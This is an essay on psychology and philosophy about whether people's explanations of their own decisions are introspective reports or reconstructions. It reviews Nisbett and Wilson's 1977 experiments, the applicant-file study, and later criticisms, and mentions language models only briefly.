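# Do people know why they decided? Explanations of one's own decisions as report or reconstruction

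## What it would mean to know how one decided

A self-explanation is a person's or a system's own account of why it decided as it did. Suppose Ana has looked at two flats with the same rent. One is small and five minutes from the station; the other is much larger and half an hour's walk away. She signs for the small one, and when a friend asks why, she says she wanted the short commute.

A woman explaining why she chose a flat may be reporting what went on in her mind as she chose, or she may be putting together a likely story from what she believes about flats and the people who rent them. Psychologists and philosophers have long disputed which of these people generally do. The dispute matters in practice because social scientists use such answers as data. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) lists surveys that asked people why they had moved house, married, divorced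 or joined a voluntary organisation. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) points out that many therapies assume clients can become aware of what drives their bad decisions, while "nudges", which change the setting of a choice, appeal partly because of the opposite assumption. The same question arises about language models, which now explain their own answers on request.

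People asked how they recalled their mother's maiden name usually say that it just came to them, but when asked why they took their job, they talk at length. Nisbett and Wilson argue that anyone who denies that people can observe their own reasoning must explain where such ready answers come from.

### Where the answer could come from

Ana might know why she decided through direct access, which is knowledge of one's own decision process that does not rest on inference from behaviour or on general beliefs. Morris and colleagues compare it to hearing a song in one's head, rather than inferring from one's humming that a song must be playing there. Philosophers discuss this as introspection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010), most of them require that the process yield knowledge only of one's own mind, and only of current or very recent states. Many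 also require that the knowledge be direct, though directness is hard to define. Under the time limit, if Ana's friend asks a month after the viewing, Ana can no longer introspect on the decision and can at most remember it.

She can remember only what she was conscious of at the time. In the small flat she may have thought, in so many words, that she could sleep until eight. The philosopher Auguste Comte had objected that a thinker cannot split in two and watch himself think, so William James, one of the founders of American psychology, favoured catching such thoughts just after they occur. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the German psychologist Wilhelm Wundt objected that this method can find only what one still remembers, and that association can add elements from other occasions. Nisbett and Wilson expect explanations to become more stereotyped as time passes, because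 people forget what was in front of them and fill the gap with general beliefs. Ericsson and Simon were more hopeful about verbal reports. They modelled how people produce such reports and used the model to identify the conditions that make them reliable, as Von Eckhardt (2017) describes in *Introspection, psychology of*.

Ana could also learn about herself by watching what she does. Daryl Bem's self-perception theory holds that people infer their own attitudes from their behaviour when internal cues are weak or ambiguous. If Ana notices that she has turned down three flats far from a station, she may conclude that she cares about her commute, much as her friend might. In a 1970 experiment, Bem and McConnell asked people who had changed their opinion after writing an essay against it what they had thought a week earlier. The participants reported their new opinion as their old one. This fits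 Bem's theory, but the rival theory of cognitive dissonance also predicts the change of opinion. It holds that people change an attitude to relieve the discomfort of having acted against it. Greenwald (1975) argued that experiments of this sort could not decide between the two theories.

Finally, she could rely on a causal theory, a general belief, usually shared in a culture, about what leads people to choose, judge or feel as they do. Nisbett and Wilson trace these beliefs to several origins. Some are explicit rules, such as that drivers stop when the light changes. Others are unspoken assumptions, such as that a ballplayer endorses an aftershave because the maker pays him, or patterns that someone thinks she has noticed in herself, such as bad temper after a poor round of golf. Without any of these, people can still link a cause to an effect merely because the two seem related in meaning.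 In one of their examples, a guest says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. On their account, he need not have looked inward to say this. He could have asked himself why people enjoy parties, thought of the obvious answer, and checked that nobody he strongly disliked was there. Ana could likewise reason that people with jobs in town like to live near stations, that she has a job in town, and that the commute must therefore have been her reason.

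Nisbett and Wilson hold that people mostly explain their decisions by causal theories, and some later theorists go further, describing the mind as constantly interpreting itself. But a single explanation can draw on several sources. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is implausible that any one process, or even a few, could account for all self-knowledge. A post-hoc reconstruction, an explanation put together after the decision from whatever seems plausible, may therefore contain a real memory or two along with general beliefs about causes.

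### What an explanation can get right

Much of the argument over these sources has confused different things, beginning with the content of a thought and the process that produced it. Nisbett and Wilson grant that people know a great deal about themselves that outsiders do not: their own history, what they are attending to, what they feel and what they plan. All of that is content. An acquaintance of theirs claimed to know exactly how he had retrieved his mother's maiden name. He said he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. Presumably he had, but that does not explain how he retrieved the uncle's name. Similarly, Ana may be right that she thought about sleeping until eight and still not know whether the thought affected her choice.

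The difference becomes sharper with numbers. An attribute weight is a number for how much one feature of an option, such as the size of a home, counts in a person's choices. Say the small flat scores 3 for size and 9 for closeness to the station, and the large flat 8 and 2. If Ana multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results, then weights of 0.3 for size and 0.7 for closeness give the small flat 7.2 and the large one 3.8. Exchange the two weights and the large flat wins, by 6.2 to 4.8. Ana can know perfectly well that she considered both size and distance without knowing the weights. Nor can anyone read them off her one decision, since the small flat comes out ahead whenever closeness counts for more than five-sevenths as much as size. It takes many choices to narrow them down. (People often skip the sum altogether and use a shortcut, such as going by the one feature that matters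 most to them, and which shortcut they used is again a fact about process.)

People could be ignorant of such matters without anything like Freudian repression. Wilson and Dunn (2004), in *Self-Knowledge*, attribute most of this ignorance to the architecture of the mind, in which many processes run outside consciousness and introspection cannot reach them. They cite joggers who gave higher estimates of a hill's steepness after a long run, although they could still set a tilting board to match its slope accurately. A jogger can tell how steep the hill looks, but she can't tell by introspection that her tired legs have made it look steeper, even though she has no motive for hiding this from herself.

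People also confuse whether an explanation is true with how the person giving it arrived at it. A faithful explanation names what actually produced the decision; a plausible explanation convinces a listener, whether or not it is faithful. Suppose that the short commute did settle the matter for Ana, but she has since forgotten her train of thought and now works out her answer from the general belief about people with jobs in town. Her explanation is entirely a reconstruction, yet it is both plausible and faithful. This is not surprising, because causal theories would hardly survive if they were usually false. Nisbett and Wilson say that such theories mislead mainly when people apply them to a case they do not fit. In their example of a correct answer, a stranger hits a man in the street. Asked why he dislikes the stranger, the man will give the right reason, and so would anyone else who heard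 the story.

Confabulation here means giving a sincere explanation that isn't based on knowledge of the real cause, without realizing that it isn't. This excludes lies and open guesses ("probably the commute, I really don't remember"). But if Ana confidently names the commute based only on the general belief, she is confabulating, even though she happens to be right.

A justification gives reasons in favour of a decision, which need not be what caused it. Suppose the agent showed Ana the small flat in sunshine and the large one in heavy rain, and that she would have taken the large one if the weather had been reversed. The short commute is still a reason to take the small flat, and a friend thinking of moving to the same street would want to hear about the trains, not the weather. Someone who asks "Why that one?" may want either the cause or the justification, and in everyday conversation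 it is seldom clear which. An experimenter who wants to know about causes can easily be given a justification and then score it as an error.

### Changing a cause and asking about it

An outsider who wants to check Ana's answer has to find out what led her to choose as she did. One way is to change a possible cause and see whether people name it. For example, an experimenter could randomly assign 200 people to two groups of 100. The first group views the two flats as they are, and the second views them with coffee brewing in the small one. If 40 people in the first group choose the small flat and 60 in the second do, the coffee made a difference. The experimenter then asks those 60 why they chose it, and perhaps asks directly whether the coffee influenced them.

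If nobody mentions the coffee and all 60 deny its influence, some of them are wrong. But about 40 would probably have taken the small flat anyway, so their denials may be close to the truth. Nisbett and Wilson accept a similar point about their own experiments, that the cause under study may often have been necessary for a response but not sufficient, so people could rightly say that something else mattered more. They also allow that some people may deny an influence because admitting it would make them look silly.

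Even plain errors show only that whatever access people have is not enough to answer such questions accurately seconds or minutes later. They do not show that access is always absent. To establish that, Nisbett and Wilson write, an experimenter would have to interrupt the process as it was happening, warn people to attend to it and coach them in observing themselves. Nisbett and Wilson also remark that a number of known influences on judgment would disappear if people noticed them, because people would correct for them. The influences left for experimenters to study are therefore disproportionately the unnoticed ones, and the rate of error about them is a poor guide to how often someone like Ana is wrong about her commute.

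People can also err by naming a cause that had no effect. Suppose the agent tells half of the viewers that the last tenant was happy, and the remark doesn't change the totals, but most of those who heard it say it encouraged them. They very likely based their answer on what ought to encourage a tenant. But the question itself may have suggested the answer, or the remark may have attracted some viewers and put off others, so that its average effect was zero. Even when people correctly name a cause, the result doesn't show how they reached their answer. Viewers who say the coffee influenced them may have felt its effect, or they may have heard that estate agents use it.

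A variant of the procedure leaves the causes alone and falsifies the outcome. The agent hands Ana the papers for the large flat as though she had picked it, and asks her why she did. Choice blindness is the failure to object when shown an option one did not choose as if one had chosen it. If Ana praises the extra bedroom, she cannot be reporting why she chose this flat, since she did not choose it. Her silence about the swap is ambiguous, however, because she may have noticed it and been too polite or too puzzled to say so. Noticing such a swap without saying so is called covert detection.

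### Comparing the decider with an outsider

A person can explain a decision correctly by relying on a theory of what causes such decisions, so accuracy alone does not establish direct access to how the decision was made. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed a stricter standard, the observer comparison, under which a person's report is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than the explanations of observers working from a general description of the situation.

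What the comparison can rule out depends on what the observer sees. An observer who reads only a description of the flats has little to go on besides the causal theories most people share, so if Ana does better, she may simply have been watching her own behaviour, as Bem supposed. Morris and colleagues therefore let their observers see every choice the decider had made. They also paid the observers for accuracy, since an observer can do worse just by not trying.

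Suppose Ana and the observer do equally well and both are right. Then nothing in her answer requires direct access, and Nisbett and Wilson would say there is no reason to assume any. This argument from economy doesn't disprove direct access, though. Ana may hear a song in her head while her friend works out the tune from her humming, and both will name it correctly. A tie in which both are wrong in the same way is stronger evidence against direct access. If Ana had some private view of the process, her answers should have differed from the observer's at exactly the points where the common theory is false. The observer could even do better than Ana. Nisbett and Wilson expect this now and then, when something vivid but without influence is on the decider's mind and not on the observer's.

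If Ana does better, she has information that the observer lacks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person can have a privileged view of her own mind, as someone holding a kaleidoscope has of its patterns, and still misdescribe what she sees. Ana could also have such information without direct access to how she decided. Nisbett and Wilson point to a man who knows from experience that he loathes being slapped on the back by strangers, and to an 18-year-old who can say that the loud band improved a party where a 40-year-old would guess that it spoiled it. Morris and colleagues raise the same difficulty about choosing a home. Someone from Manhattan might infer that she is unusually willing to give up space for location, and so explain her choice better than a stranger could, without having observed any part of how she made it.

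## Stockings, word pairs and a disliked teacher: the experiments of 1977

The observer comparison comes late in Nisbett and Wilson's article. Most of the article is about the more basic question of whether people correctly identify the causes of their own judgments. Its thesis has three parts. First, people often cannot report accurately how a particular stimulus affected a judgment or choice, and sometimes they fail to notice the stimulus, their own response, or that any process connected the two. Second, when they explain themselves anyway, they may rely on causal theories rather than memory of the process. Third, even their correct reports come from causal theories that happen to fit the case.

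People are right about themselves much of the time, and without the claim about correct reports, Nisbett and Wilson might have to credit those successes to direct access. They also use the claim to predict that people will be right when the real cause comes easily to mind, is a plausible cause of the response, and has few plausible rivals that had no influence. People should go wrong about causes that they would not think of or would not believe. Nisbett and Wilson's examples include the order in which someone examines things, another person's posture or tone of voice, and events that did not happen, such as a friendly remark that an acquaintance never made. People should also miss small causes of large effects. Insomniacs in one of Nisbett's earlier studies blamed stress or chronic anxiety and overlooked the overheated bedroom.

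Some of the evidence came from older experiments. In 1966 Nisbett and Schachter gave volunteers a series of electric shocks of increasing strength. Before the shocks, some took a dummy pill that they were told would cause palpitations and trembling hands. These volunteers tolerated four times as much current as those who could blame their symptoms only on the shocks, presumably because they blamed the pill for their symptoms. Yet only 3 of the 12 in the pill group reported having thought this. A typical volunteer suggested that he had got used to shocks from building radios as a boy. When the experimenter explained the hypothesis, volunteers usually said that other people might reason that way but that they had not. Similarly, Latané and Darley found that people were less likely to help someone in distress when more bystanders were present, and that their participants denied this influence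 however they were asked about it.

Nisbett and Wilson did not want to base their argument on such studies. The experimenters had often deceived their participants, and few people would like to admit that they left someone in distress because other people were there. Nisbett and Wilson therefore ran a series of small studies on ordinary judgments with little at stake, and took care that participants knew what they had been shown and how they had responded.

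### Influences that people missed

In one study, 81 male students memorised pairs of words and then did a word-association task in which they had to name, for instance, a detergent. Some had learned the pair "ocean-moon", which the experimenters expected to make them think of the brand Tide. Eight such cues doubled the frequency of the target words on average, from 10% to 20%. Immediately afterwards, the experimenters asked the students why they had given each answer. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned one. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box. When the experimenters asked about the pairs directly, about a third of the students said that the words had probably had an effect.

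To judge whether a third was a substantial level of awareness, Nisbett and Wilson calculated an "awareness ratio" for each target word. They divided the number of students who reported an influence by the number whom the cue had influenced. They estimated the second number by subtracting the number of uncued students who gave the target word from the number of cued students who gave it.

Suppose that 50 students learn the pair and 50 do not, and that 10 of the cued students and 5 of the uncued ones answer "Tide". About five of the ten cued students would then have said "Tide" anyway, and the pair accounts for the other five answers. If five of the ten report an influence, the ratio is 5 divided by 5, or 100%, whichever five they are. They may be exactly the five who owe their answer to the pair, which would be perfect awareness. They may also be the other five, in which case all ten are wrong,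 because half claim an influence that made no difference to their answer and half miss one that did. The ratio cannot show which students the pair influenced, because nobody knows what each would have said without it.

Only extreme ratios reveal much about individuals. If no one reports an influence, then everyone the word pair influenced missed it. If 12 cued and 7 uncued students say "Tide" and all 12 report an influence, the ratio is 240%, and about seven of them are claiming too much. The actual ratios ranged from 0 to 244%, which suggests that both errors occurred. However, the denominator is an imprecise estimate. With 50 students in each group, chance alone would often shift a difference of 5 by about three either way, and the same five reports would then give a ratio anywhere from 63% to 250%. The subtraction also doesn't account for students whom the pair put off saying "Tide", or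 who merely thought of it faster.

Comparing the eight words gives stronger evidence. Nisbett and Wilson described the study to outsiders and asked them how likely each pair was to affect the answers. The outsiders' judgments correlated positively with the students' reports, while both correlated slightly negatively with the real effects. The students thus tended to report an influence where it sounded likely. If they had sensed the pairs' influence, they should have reported it more often for the pairs that had the largest effect.

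Nisbett and Wilson came upon the stockings result, by far the most famous of the set, by accident while trying to find out whether a garment's smell affects how people judge it. That attempt failed, but they noticed that a garment's position affected people's judgments. In what looked like a consumer survey, they asked passers-by in shops which of several garments was the best quality. In one study 378 people compared four different nightgowns, and in another 52 people compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People favoured the garment on the far right in both studies, and they preferred the rightmost stockings to the leftmost by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position when asked to explain their choice, and when asked directly whether it could have affected them, virtually all said no, usually with a worried look at the interviewer.

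*The Halo Effect* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) gives a full account of the teacher study, which their review article describes only briefly. A halo effect occurs when an overall impression of a person influences judgments of that person's particular features. In the study, 118 students each watched one of two seven-minute interviews with the same Belgian instructor. In the warm version he said he enjoyed class discussion, and in the cold version he said he set weekly quizzes because he could not trust students to do the reading otherwise. His average rating on an eight-point scale of liking was 5.48 in the warm version and 3.18 in the cold one. Most students who saw the warm version found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, though the group split about evenly over his accent. Most of those who saw the cold version found all three irritating.

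He might simply have scowled more in the cold version. To check, the experimenters showed the two films without sound to 34 other students, whose ratings of his appearance and mannerisms hardly differed between the versions. (This was no check on his accent, which could have been harsher when he was playing the cold part.)

The experimenters then asked 34 of the original students how much their liking for the teacher had influenced their ratings of his features. Most said it had not influenced them. One young woman insisted, "Before he even began talking, I made my judgment about his appearance". The experimenters asked another 56 students the reverse question, how much his features had influenced their liking for him. Those who had seen the cold teacher said on balance that his appearance, mannerisms and accent had each made them like him less. According to Nisbett and Wilson, the students'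 dislike of him had instead lowered their ratings of these features.

That is partly right. The students who denied that their liking had coloured their ratings were, as a group, mistaken, since the manipulation had a large effect on those ratings. But the students who blamed his accent may not have been mistaken. Nisbett and Wilson allow that his features may have been unattractive to begin with. A grating accent can make people like a teacher less even while their dislike makes the accent grate more, and to rule this out the experimenters would have had to vary the accent. No single student got the whole relationship backwards, because different students answered the two questions. The review article also simplifies the results for the warm teacher. It reports that students denied that his features had affected their liking, but in the full account a majority said this only about his appearance.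 For his mannerisms and accent, roughly equal numbers said that the feature had made them like him more, made them like him less, or made no difference.

People can overlook an influence only if it exists, so it matters whether these effects appear in other studies. The position effect appeared in both of Nisbett and Wilson's own shop studies. *When You're Hot, You're Hot!*, a related experiment on teaching, led some students to believe that a lecturer was warm and others that he was cold. Those who expected warmth found him a more effective teacher, more humorous and less irritable. This supports the general idea of a halo, though in a weaker form than the Belgian teacher study, because students have to guess a good deal about traits such as ruthlessness, whereas those in the 1977 study could see the man's face. The results also concern how students saw the lecturer, so they don't show whether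 students notice such an influence.

### Influences that people imagined

In the remaining studies, people mostly made the opposite error. In one, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown in the bath. Some read the full scene. Others read a version that left out a description of the baby's messy crib, a description of the baby herself, or both. Leaving out a passage changed the average rating of the scene's emotional impact by less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. But 86% of the readers who had seen the crib passage said it had made the scene more powerful. Two-thirds of those who had read the description of the baby said it had made a difference, and those who thought it had strengthened the scene outnumbered those who thought it had weakened it by two and a half to one. Readers who had not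 seen the passages predicted almost exactly the same effects.

The crib passage is unlikely to have had opposite effects on different readers that cancelled out. If 86% of readers really were more moved, the average effect on the other 14% would have to have been about six times as large in the opposite direction. A more serious possibility is that the passage had a positive effect too small for a study of 152 people to detect. In that case the readers were right about the direction of the effect, though they may have been wrong about its size.

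Ninety students watched a short documentary about poor Jews in large cities. Some heard a power saw running in the hall outside, some saw the picture out of focus, and the rest watched undisturbed. Neither disturbance lowered the ratings of the film, which were if anything slightly higher. The experimenter then apologised for the conditions and asked the students to mark, beside each of their three ratings, whether the noise or the poor focus had influenced it. Of those who had heard the saw, 55% said that it had lowered at least one rating. Only 27% of those who had watched the blurred film said the same about the focus. Nisbett and Wilson call the answers about focus their one case of reasonably good accuracy, but the result is a little hard to reconcile with their theory. A blurred picture seems at least as plausible a reason for enjoying a film less as a noise in the hall, so if their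 theory is right, people should have blamed it just as readily.

In another study, 75 male students predicted how much electric shock they would take in an experiment. Some were told in the description of the experiment that the shocks would do "no permanent damage". This assurance made no difference to their predictions, but most of those who read it said it had affected them, and more than 80% of these said it had made them willing to take more shock.

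All these studies depend on showing that something had no effect, which is hard to do. They also give participants a reason to agree with the experimenter, as Nisbett and Wilson admit. Someone who has just received an apology for a noise may think it natural to agree that the noise was a nuisance.

An unpublished study by Borgida, Nisbett and Tversky is less open to this complaint. Its 60 participants guessed how students had behaved on average in three experiments, and some first learned how one particular student had behaved. This information pulled their guesses strongly towards that student's behaviour in some cases and not at all in others. As with the word pairs, the participants' answers did not follow the size of the real effect, and they reported relying on the information moderately every time. A wish to be agreeable might explain why they overstated its influence where it had none,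 but not why they understated it where it was strong.

### How much the errors prove

Nisbett and Wilson say they chose these situations largely because they expected people to be wrong about them, which is another reason not to treat the error rate as typical. But they also report that they were bad at choosing. Most of the factors they expected to have an effect had none, many they expected to have no effect did have one, and in general they predicted the effects no better than their participants reported them.

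This makes the selection less worrying, since it is hard to choose studies that favor a conclusion without knowing how they will turn out. It also fits the idea that psychologists and their participants draw on much the same beliefs about what influences people. But it also shows how hard the questions were. Someone who cannot detect an effect that two psychologists also failed to foresee may still know why she turned down a job in another city. None of the studies tested what people can report while they are deciding.

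Embarrassment could account for some of the denials. "Because it was on the right" is a silly reason to give for preferring a pair of stockings, and the interviewer got worried looks for suggesting it. Nisbett and Wilson concede this point about the stockings. A student might also be reluctant to admit that he had rated a teacher's looks lower because he disliked the teacher's views on quizzes. Embarrassment is a much weaker explanation for the word pairs, since having "ocean-moon" on one's mind is not shameful, and a third of the students readily accepted the suggestion that the words had influenced them. Embarrassment also cannot explain why people claimed influences that had not affected them.

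### Causes and reasons

The philosopher Constantine Sandis thinks the shoppers answered correctly and the psychologists misunderstood them. Sandis (2015), in *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons*, distinguishes the causes of an action from what he calls agential reasons, the considerations on which a person acts. He imagines a Professor Moody, whose marking varies with his mood although he believes he marks purely on merit. On a bad day, Moody gives an essay a low mark because it seems to him to lack structure. His mood explains why the structure struck him as poor. But his reason for the low mark was the lack of structure he perceived, even if the essay was well organised, because he did not consider his mood when deciding on the mark.

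In the same way, the position of the stockings may have caused a shopper to think that one pair was smoother than the rest, and she then chose it for that reason. If so, she reported her reason correctly even though she was wrong about the stockings. Sandis supports this by pointing out that BSE may be the reason for a cow's death, but it makes no sense to talk about the cow's reason for dying. "Why did you choose that pair?" can be a request for either sort of reason, and he complains that Nisbett and Wilson switch between the two without distinguishing them. The wording of the survey helps his case, because the interviewers had asked which article was the best quality, so a shopper who then talked about the weave was answering their question.

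An agential reason is more than a justification because the person must have acted on it. Sandis therefore needs the shoppers to have thought one pair was better before they chose it. *Confabulation and rational obligations for self knowledge* disagrees, arguing that because the stockings were all the same, the shoppers would not in general have based their preference on any reason they perceived, even though they offered reasons when asked.

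That inference is too quick, because people can perceive differences between identical things. Sandis cites a market-research test from the 1950s in which housewives tried the same detergent in three differently coloured boxes for a few weeks. They complained that the detergent in the yellow box was too strong, and some said it had ruined their clothes. The last pair of stockings may likewise have felt a little softer to the shoppers, in which case they truthfully reported a false belief. Or they may have chosen it for no reason they could have named and thought of the softness only when the interviewer asked, in which case they confabulated. The experiment can't distinguish the two, since nobody asked the shoppers how each pair felt before they chose.

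Sandis's distinction is less help with the other studies. A student who blurts out "Tide" in a word-association task has not weighed any considerations, so when he explains it by saying that his mother uses Tide, he can only be naming a cause, and often the wrong one. Sandis does accept that people invent reasons when they had none, though his clearest examples are hypnosis and memory disorders. In the teacher study, the questionnaire asked how much the students' liking had "influenced" their ratings, which is a question about causes rather than an ambiguous "why?" The distinction therefore best defends the shoppers' own explanations. It is a weaker defence of their denials that position had any effect, although Sandis would like to know exactly what the interviewer asked, and in particular what position was supposed to have affected.

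### Whether the test was fair

Psychologists have made a similar objection. *Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014) sets out four criteria for a fair test of awareness. The answers should be reliable, which means they should not be affected by things that don't affect the decision, such as a wish to please the experimenter. The questions should be relevant, targeting only information that bears on the decision. They should be immediate, asked during the decision if this does not disturb it, and otherwise as soon afterwards as possible. And they should be sensitive, giving people the best chance of remembering, for example by showing them again what they saw when they decided.

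The 1977 studies do fairly well on some of these. The interviewers in the shops asked for reasons as soon as people had chosen, and the readers of *Rabbit, Run* saw the passages again before judging them. The answers are less reliable wherever embarrassment or politeness may have shaped them. Newell and Shanks's main complaint about the stockings study is that the question about position was not relevant, an argument they credit to Smith and Miller (1978).

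Newell and Shanks distinguish the immediate cause of a decision from its more remote causes. Someone orders spinach because she believes it is healthy, and she believes this because her mother told her so years ago, which she has forgotten. They think it would be wrong to call her decision unconscious, since she knows the belief she acted on. They suggest that position played a similarly remote part in the choice of stockings. People usually looked at the pairs from left to right, as Wilson and Nisbett confirmed in a 1978 paper. Suppose a shopper prefers each new pair as long as it is no worse than the one before. If none of the four pairs is worse than the last, she ends up choosing the one on the far right, even though she has compared only quality. They argue that saying position unconsciously influenced her is like saying the day of the week influenced someone who viewed a flat each day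 from Monday to Thursday and took Thursday's.

If shoppers followed this rule strictly, they would all choose the rightmost pair, but some chose the leftmost. A looser version fits the results better. Suppose the shopper compares her favourite so far with the next pair, and each comparison is a toss-up because the pairs are identical. The rightmost pair has to win only one comparison, so she chooses it half the time. The leftmost pair has to win three in a row, which happens one time in eight. The resulting ratio of four to one is close to what Nisbett and Wilson found, even though this shopper has no preference for the right. If she says that the last pair seemed a little softer, she is correctly describing the comparison that decided her choice.

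The close match may be a coincidence, and nobody has shown that the shoppers compared the stockings in this way. Even if they did, position made a difference, since moving a pair from the far left to the far right would have made it four times as likely to be chosen. A shopper who denies this is wrong about what affected the outcome, though she may be right about everything that passed through her mind. Nisbett and Wilson didn't ask the shoppers whether they had compared the pairs one after another. Newell and Shanks point out that the shoppers would have had to deny doing so to show an unconscious influence on the choice itself.

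*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) extends this line of argument to introspection in general. It argues that researchers have mistaken the psychological causes of a decision process for the process itself, and that only the process is a proper target of introspection. It also argues that they have wrongly equated introspection with reasoning about oneself or looking back afterwards. If this is right, the shoppers' ignorance of position's effect is no evidence against introspection. But people who ask why someone moved house or left a marriage usually want to know what made the difference, and on this view a person could introspect perfectly and still be unable to tell them.

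Newell and Shanks reviewed research on decisions and reached a much broader conclusion, that there is little convincing evidence of unconscious influences in the areas they cover. Sher and Winkielman (2014) agree that such evidence is only as good as the measure of awareness behind it. But they think that Newell and Shanks understate the evidence, and that the mind's organisation makes it likely that people will sometimes be unable to report what guides their behaviour. In their reply to this and other commentaries, Shanks and Newell object to assuming that all decision making is unconscious and requiring researchers to prove that conscious influences exist. The stockings study does little to settle this dispute, because both sides can explain its results. The word-pair results are harder for Newell and Shanks to explain. The students remembered the pairs, were questioned soon after the task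 and had little to be embarrassed about, yet the influences they reported were not the ones the experimenters measured.

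## A job applicant judged by participants and by outsiders

In the word-pair study, the students' reports matched outsiders' guesses better than they matched the real effects. Nisbett and Bellows (1977), in *Verbal reports about causal influences on social judgments*, designed an experiment around that comparison. They asked participants for one judgment that common beliefs should describe well and three that they should describe badly. If participants had direct access to the influences on their judgments, they should have been more accurate than outsiders on those three.

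### The applicant's file

The participants, all women, read what they believed was the file of a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The long file included a letter of recommendation and a detailed report of her interview with the centre's director. Nisbett and Bellows varied five facts independently. Four were either included in the file or left out: the applicant was very attractive, she had superb academic credentials, she had spilled a cup of coffee over the interviewer's desk, and she had been in a serious car accident. The fifth was whether the participant expected to meet the applicant or someone else. One participant might therefore read about an attractive woman who spilled her coffee, and another about a woman with none of these features.

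Each participant rated how much she liked the applicant, how intelligent the applicant seemed, and how sympathetic to clients' problems and flexible in dealing with them she expected the applicant to be. She then rated how each fact she had come across had influenced each of these judgments. For liking, the seven-point scale ran from "increased my liking a great deal" to "decreased my liking a great deal". The outsiders, who never saw a file, answered questions in summary form, such as how knowing that someone was quite attractive would influence how much they liked her.

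Nisbett and Bellows measured the real effect of each fact as the average rating from participants who had read it minus the average rating from those who had not. For each judgment, they then calculated the correlations among the five real effects, the five average reports and the five average guesses. A correlation of 1 means that two lists of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

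They expected accurate reports about intelligence, because the culture has fairly clear rules for what counts as a sign of it. They chose the other judgments because earlier research had found influences on them that few people would suspect. For example, people tend to rate someone more favourably when they expect to meet her.

| Judgment | Participants' reports and real effects | Participants' reports and outsiders' guesses |
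|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .94 | .99 |
| Liking | −.31 | .89 |
| Sympathy | .14 | .84 |
| Flexibility | .11 | .77 |

The outsiders did as well as the participants on intelligence, where their guesses correlated .98 with the real effects, and about as badly on everything else. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that the two groups were very unlikely to have reached such similar answers in different ways.

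The agreement is impressive, but each correlation rests on only five facts. With so few, a correlation of .8 or more, positive or negative, turns up by chance about one time in ten. Four high values together are much less likely to be luck, even though the same people made all four judgments. The low values are less certain, since a correlation of .14 across five facts is compatible both with fairly accurate answers and with mostly backwards ones. The result for intelligence may also depend on a single fact. If only the credentials had much effect on how intelligent the applicant seemed, anyone who knew that good marks suggest intelligence would score close to 1, whatever she believed about the coffee.

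Smith and Miller object that no result could refute the theory behind the experiment. Nisbett and Wilson attribute both accurate and inaccurate reports to causal theories, so either outcome seems to support them. The objection is strong against the thesis as a whole, particularly if "plausible cause" comes to mean any cause that people report correctly. It is weaker against this experiment, because Nisbett and Bellows predicted which judgment people would describe accurately, and the participants could have proved them wrong by giving more accurate reports than the outsiders.

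### Averages and individuals

Smith and Miller's objection to the statistics is more serious. Nisbett and Bellows averaged over all their participants, which treats the differences between people as noise. But if people have access to the causes of their judgments, each person has access only to the causes of her own. A woman who says she liked the applicant more because of the spilled coffee can be right about herself even if the coffee made most other readers like the applicant less.

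An invented example shows how much averaging can hide. Suppose Beth, Carla, Dora and Elsa each rate how much they like many applicants, so that an experimenter can work out how many points a given fact adds to or subtracts from each woman's rating. All four report these effects on their own ratings exactly. An outsider who knows nothing about them guesses that good looks add a point, spilled coffee subtracts one, and a car accident makes no difference.

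| | Good looks | Spilled coffee | Car accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beth | +3 | +1 | −2 |
| Carla | −1 | −3 | −2 |
| Dora | +3 | −3 | +2 |
| Elsa | −1 | +1 | +2 |
| Average of the four | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Outsider's guess | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The women and the outsider both get perfect scores on the averages. But when each woman is scored separately, the outsider is wrong by two points in all twelve cases, while the women make no errors. For example, he would tell Carla that good looks make her like an applicant more, when they make her like the applicant less.

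Averaging can therefore explain a tie in which both groups are right, as they were about intelligence, but it can't by itself explain why the participants did so badly on the other three judgments. If each participant had reported her own influences correctly, the average report would also have been correct, apart from chance differences in who read which file.

But people may know how they differ from one another and still get the averages wrong. Suppose that all four women report the effect of good looks as two points less favourable than it is, because they don't like to think of themselves as swayed by looks. Suppose they also report the effect of the coffee as two points more favourable than it is. Their average reports are then −1 for looks, +1 for coffee and 0 for the accident, the reverse of the truth. Yet Beth and Dora still report a more favourable effect of looks than Carla and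 Elsa do, and they are right about that difference.

Something like this may have happened in the real data. Smith and Miller obtained the ratings from the experiment and compared each participant's reports with her own judgments. According to MacCoun's *In Search of Introspection* (1983), participants who said that a fact had influenced them tended to be the ones who had given above-average ratings, and the correlations were small but significant. Smith and Miller call this clear evidence of access to mental processes.

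This is clear evidence that the reports contained some information about the individual. The source of that information is less clear, because every participant knew what ratings she had just given. A woman who had rated the applicant high on liking could infer that the facts in the file had helped, and one who had rated her low could infer that they had hurt. An outsider who saw those ratings could have made the same inferences.

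Other researchers have sorted people by what they said had influenced them, with contradictory results. Beauvois and Cambon (1997), in *On-line versus memory-based orientations and self-report validity*, describe a study by Dubois and Le Poultier in which teachers evaluated a pupil who had filled in a questionnaire measuring how far he explained events by his own actions and character. Teachers who said they had ignored the questionnaire showed the strongest bias in favour of pupils who gave such explanations, and teachers who said they had relied on it heavily showed none. But when Pansu ran a similar study with business executives assessing job applicants, the executives who said they had considered the questionnaire were the ones it had influenced.

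### Giving each person many cases

Each woman in Nisbett and Bellows's study read only one file, so she could not compare her liking for the same applicant with and without the clumsiness. Several critics, including Smith and Miller, thought it unreasonable to expect people to detect the effect of something that never varied for them. Nisbett and Ross answered in 1980 that "life itself has a between design". A student, for example, meets either a warm Belgian teacher or a cold one, and does not see the same man behave both ways. Nisbett and Ross also warned that a person who judges many cases can learn what influences her by observing her own answers, so her reports may improve without introspection.

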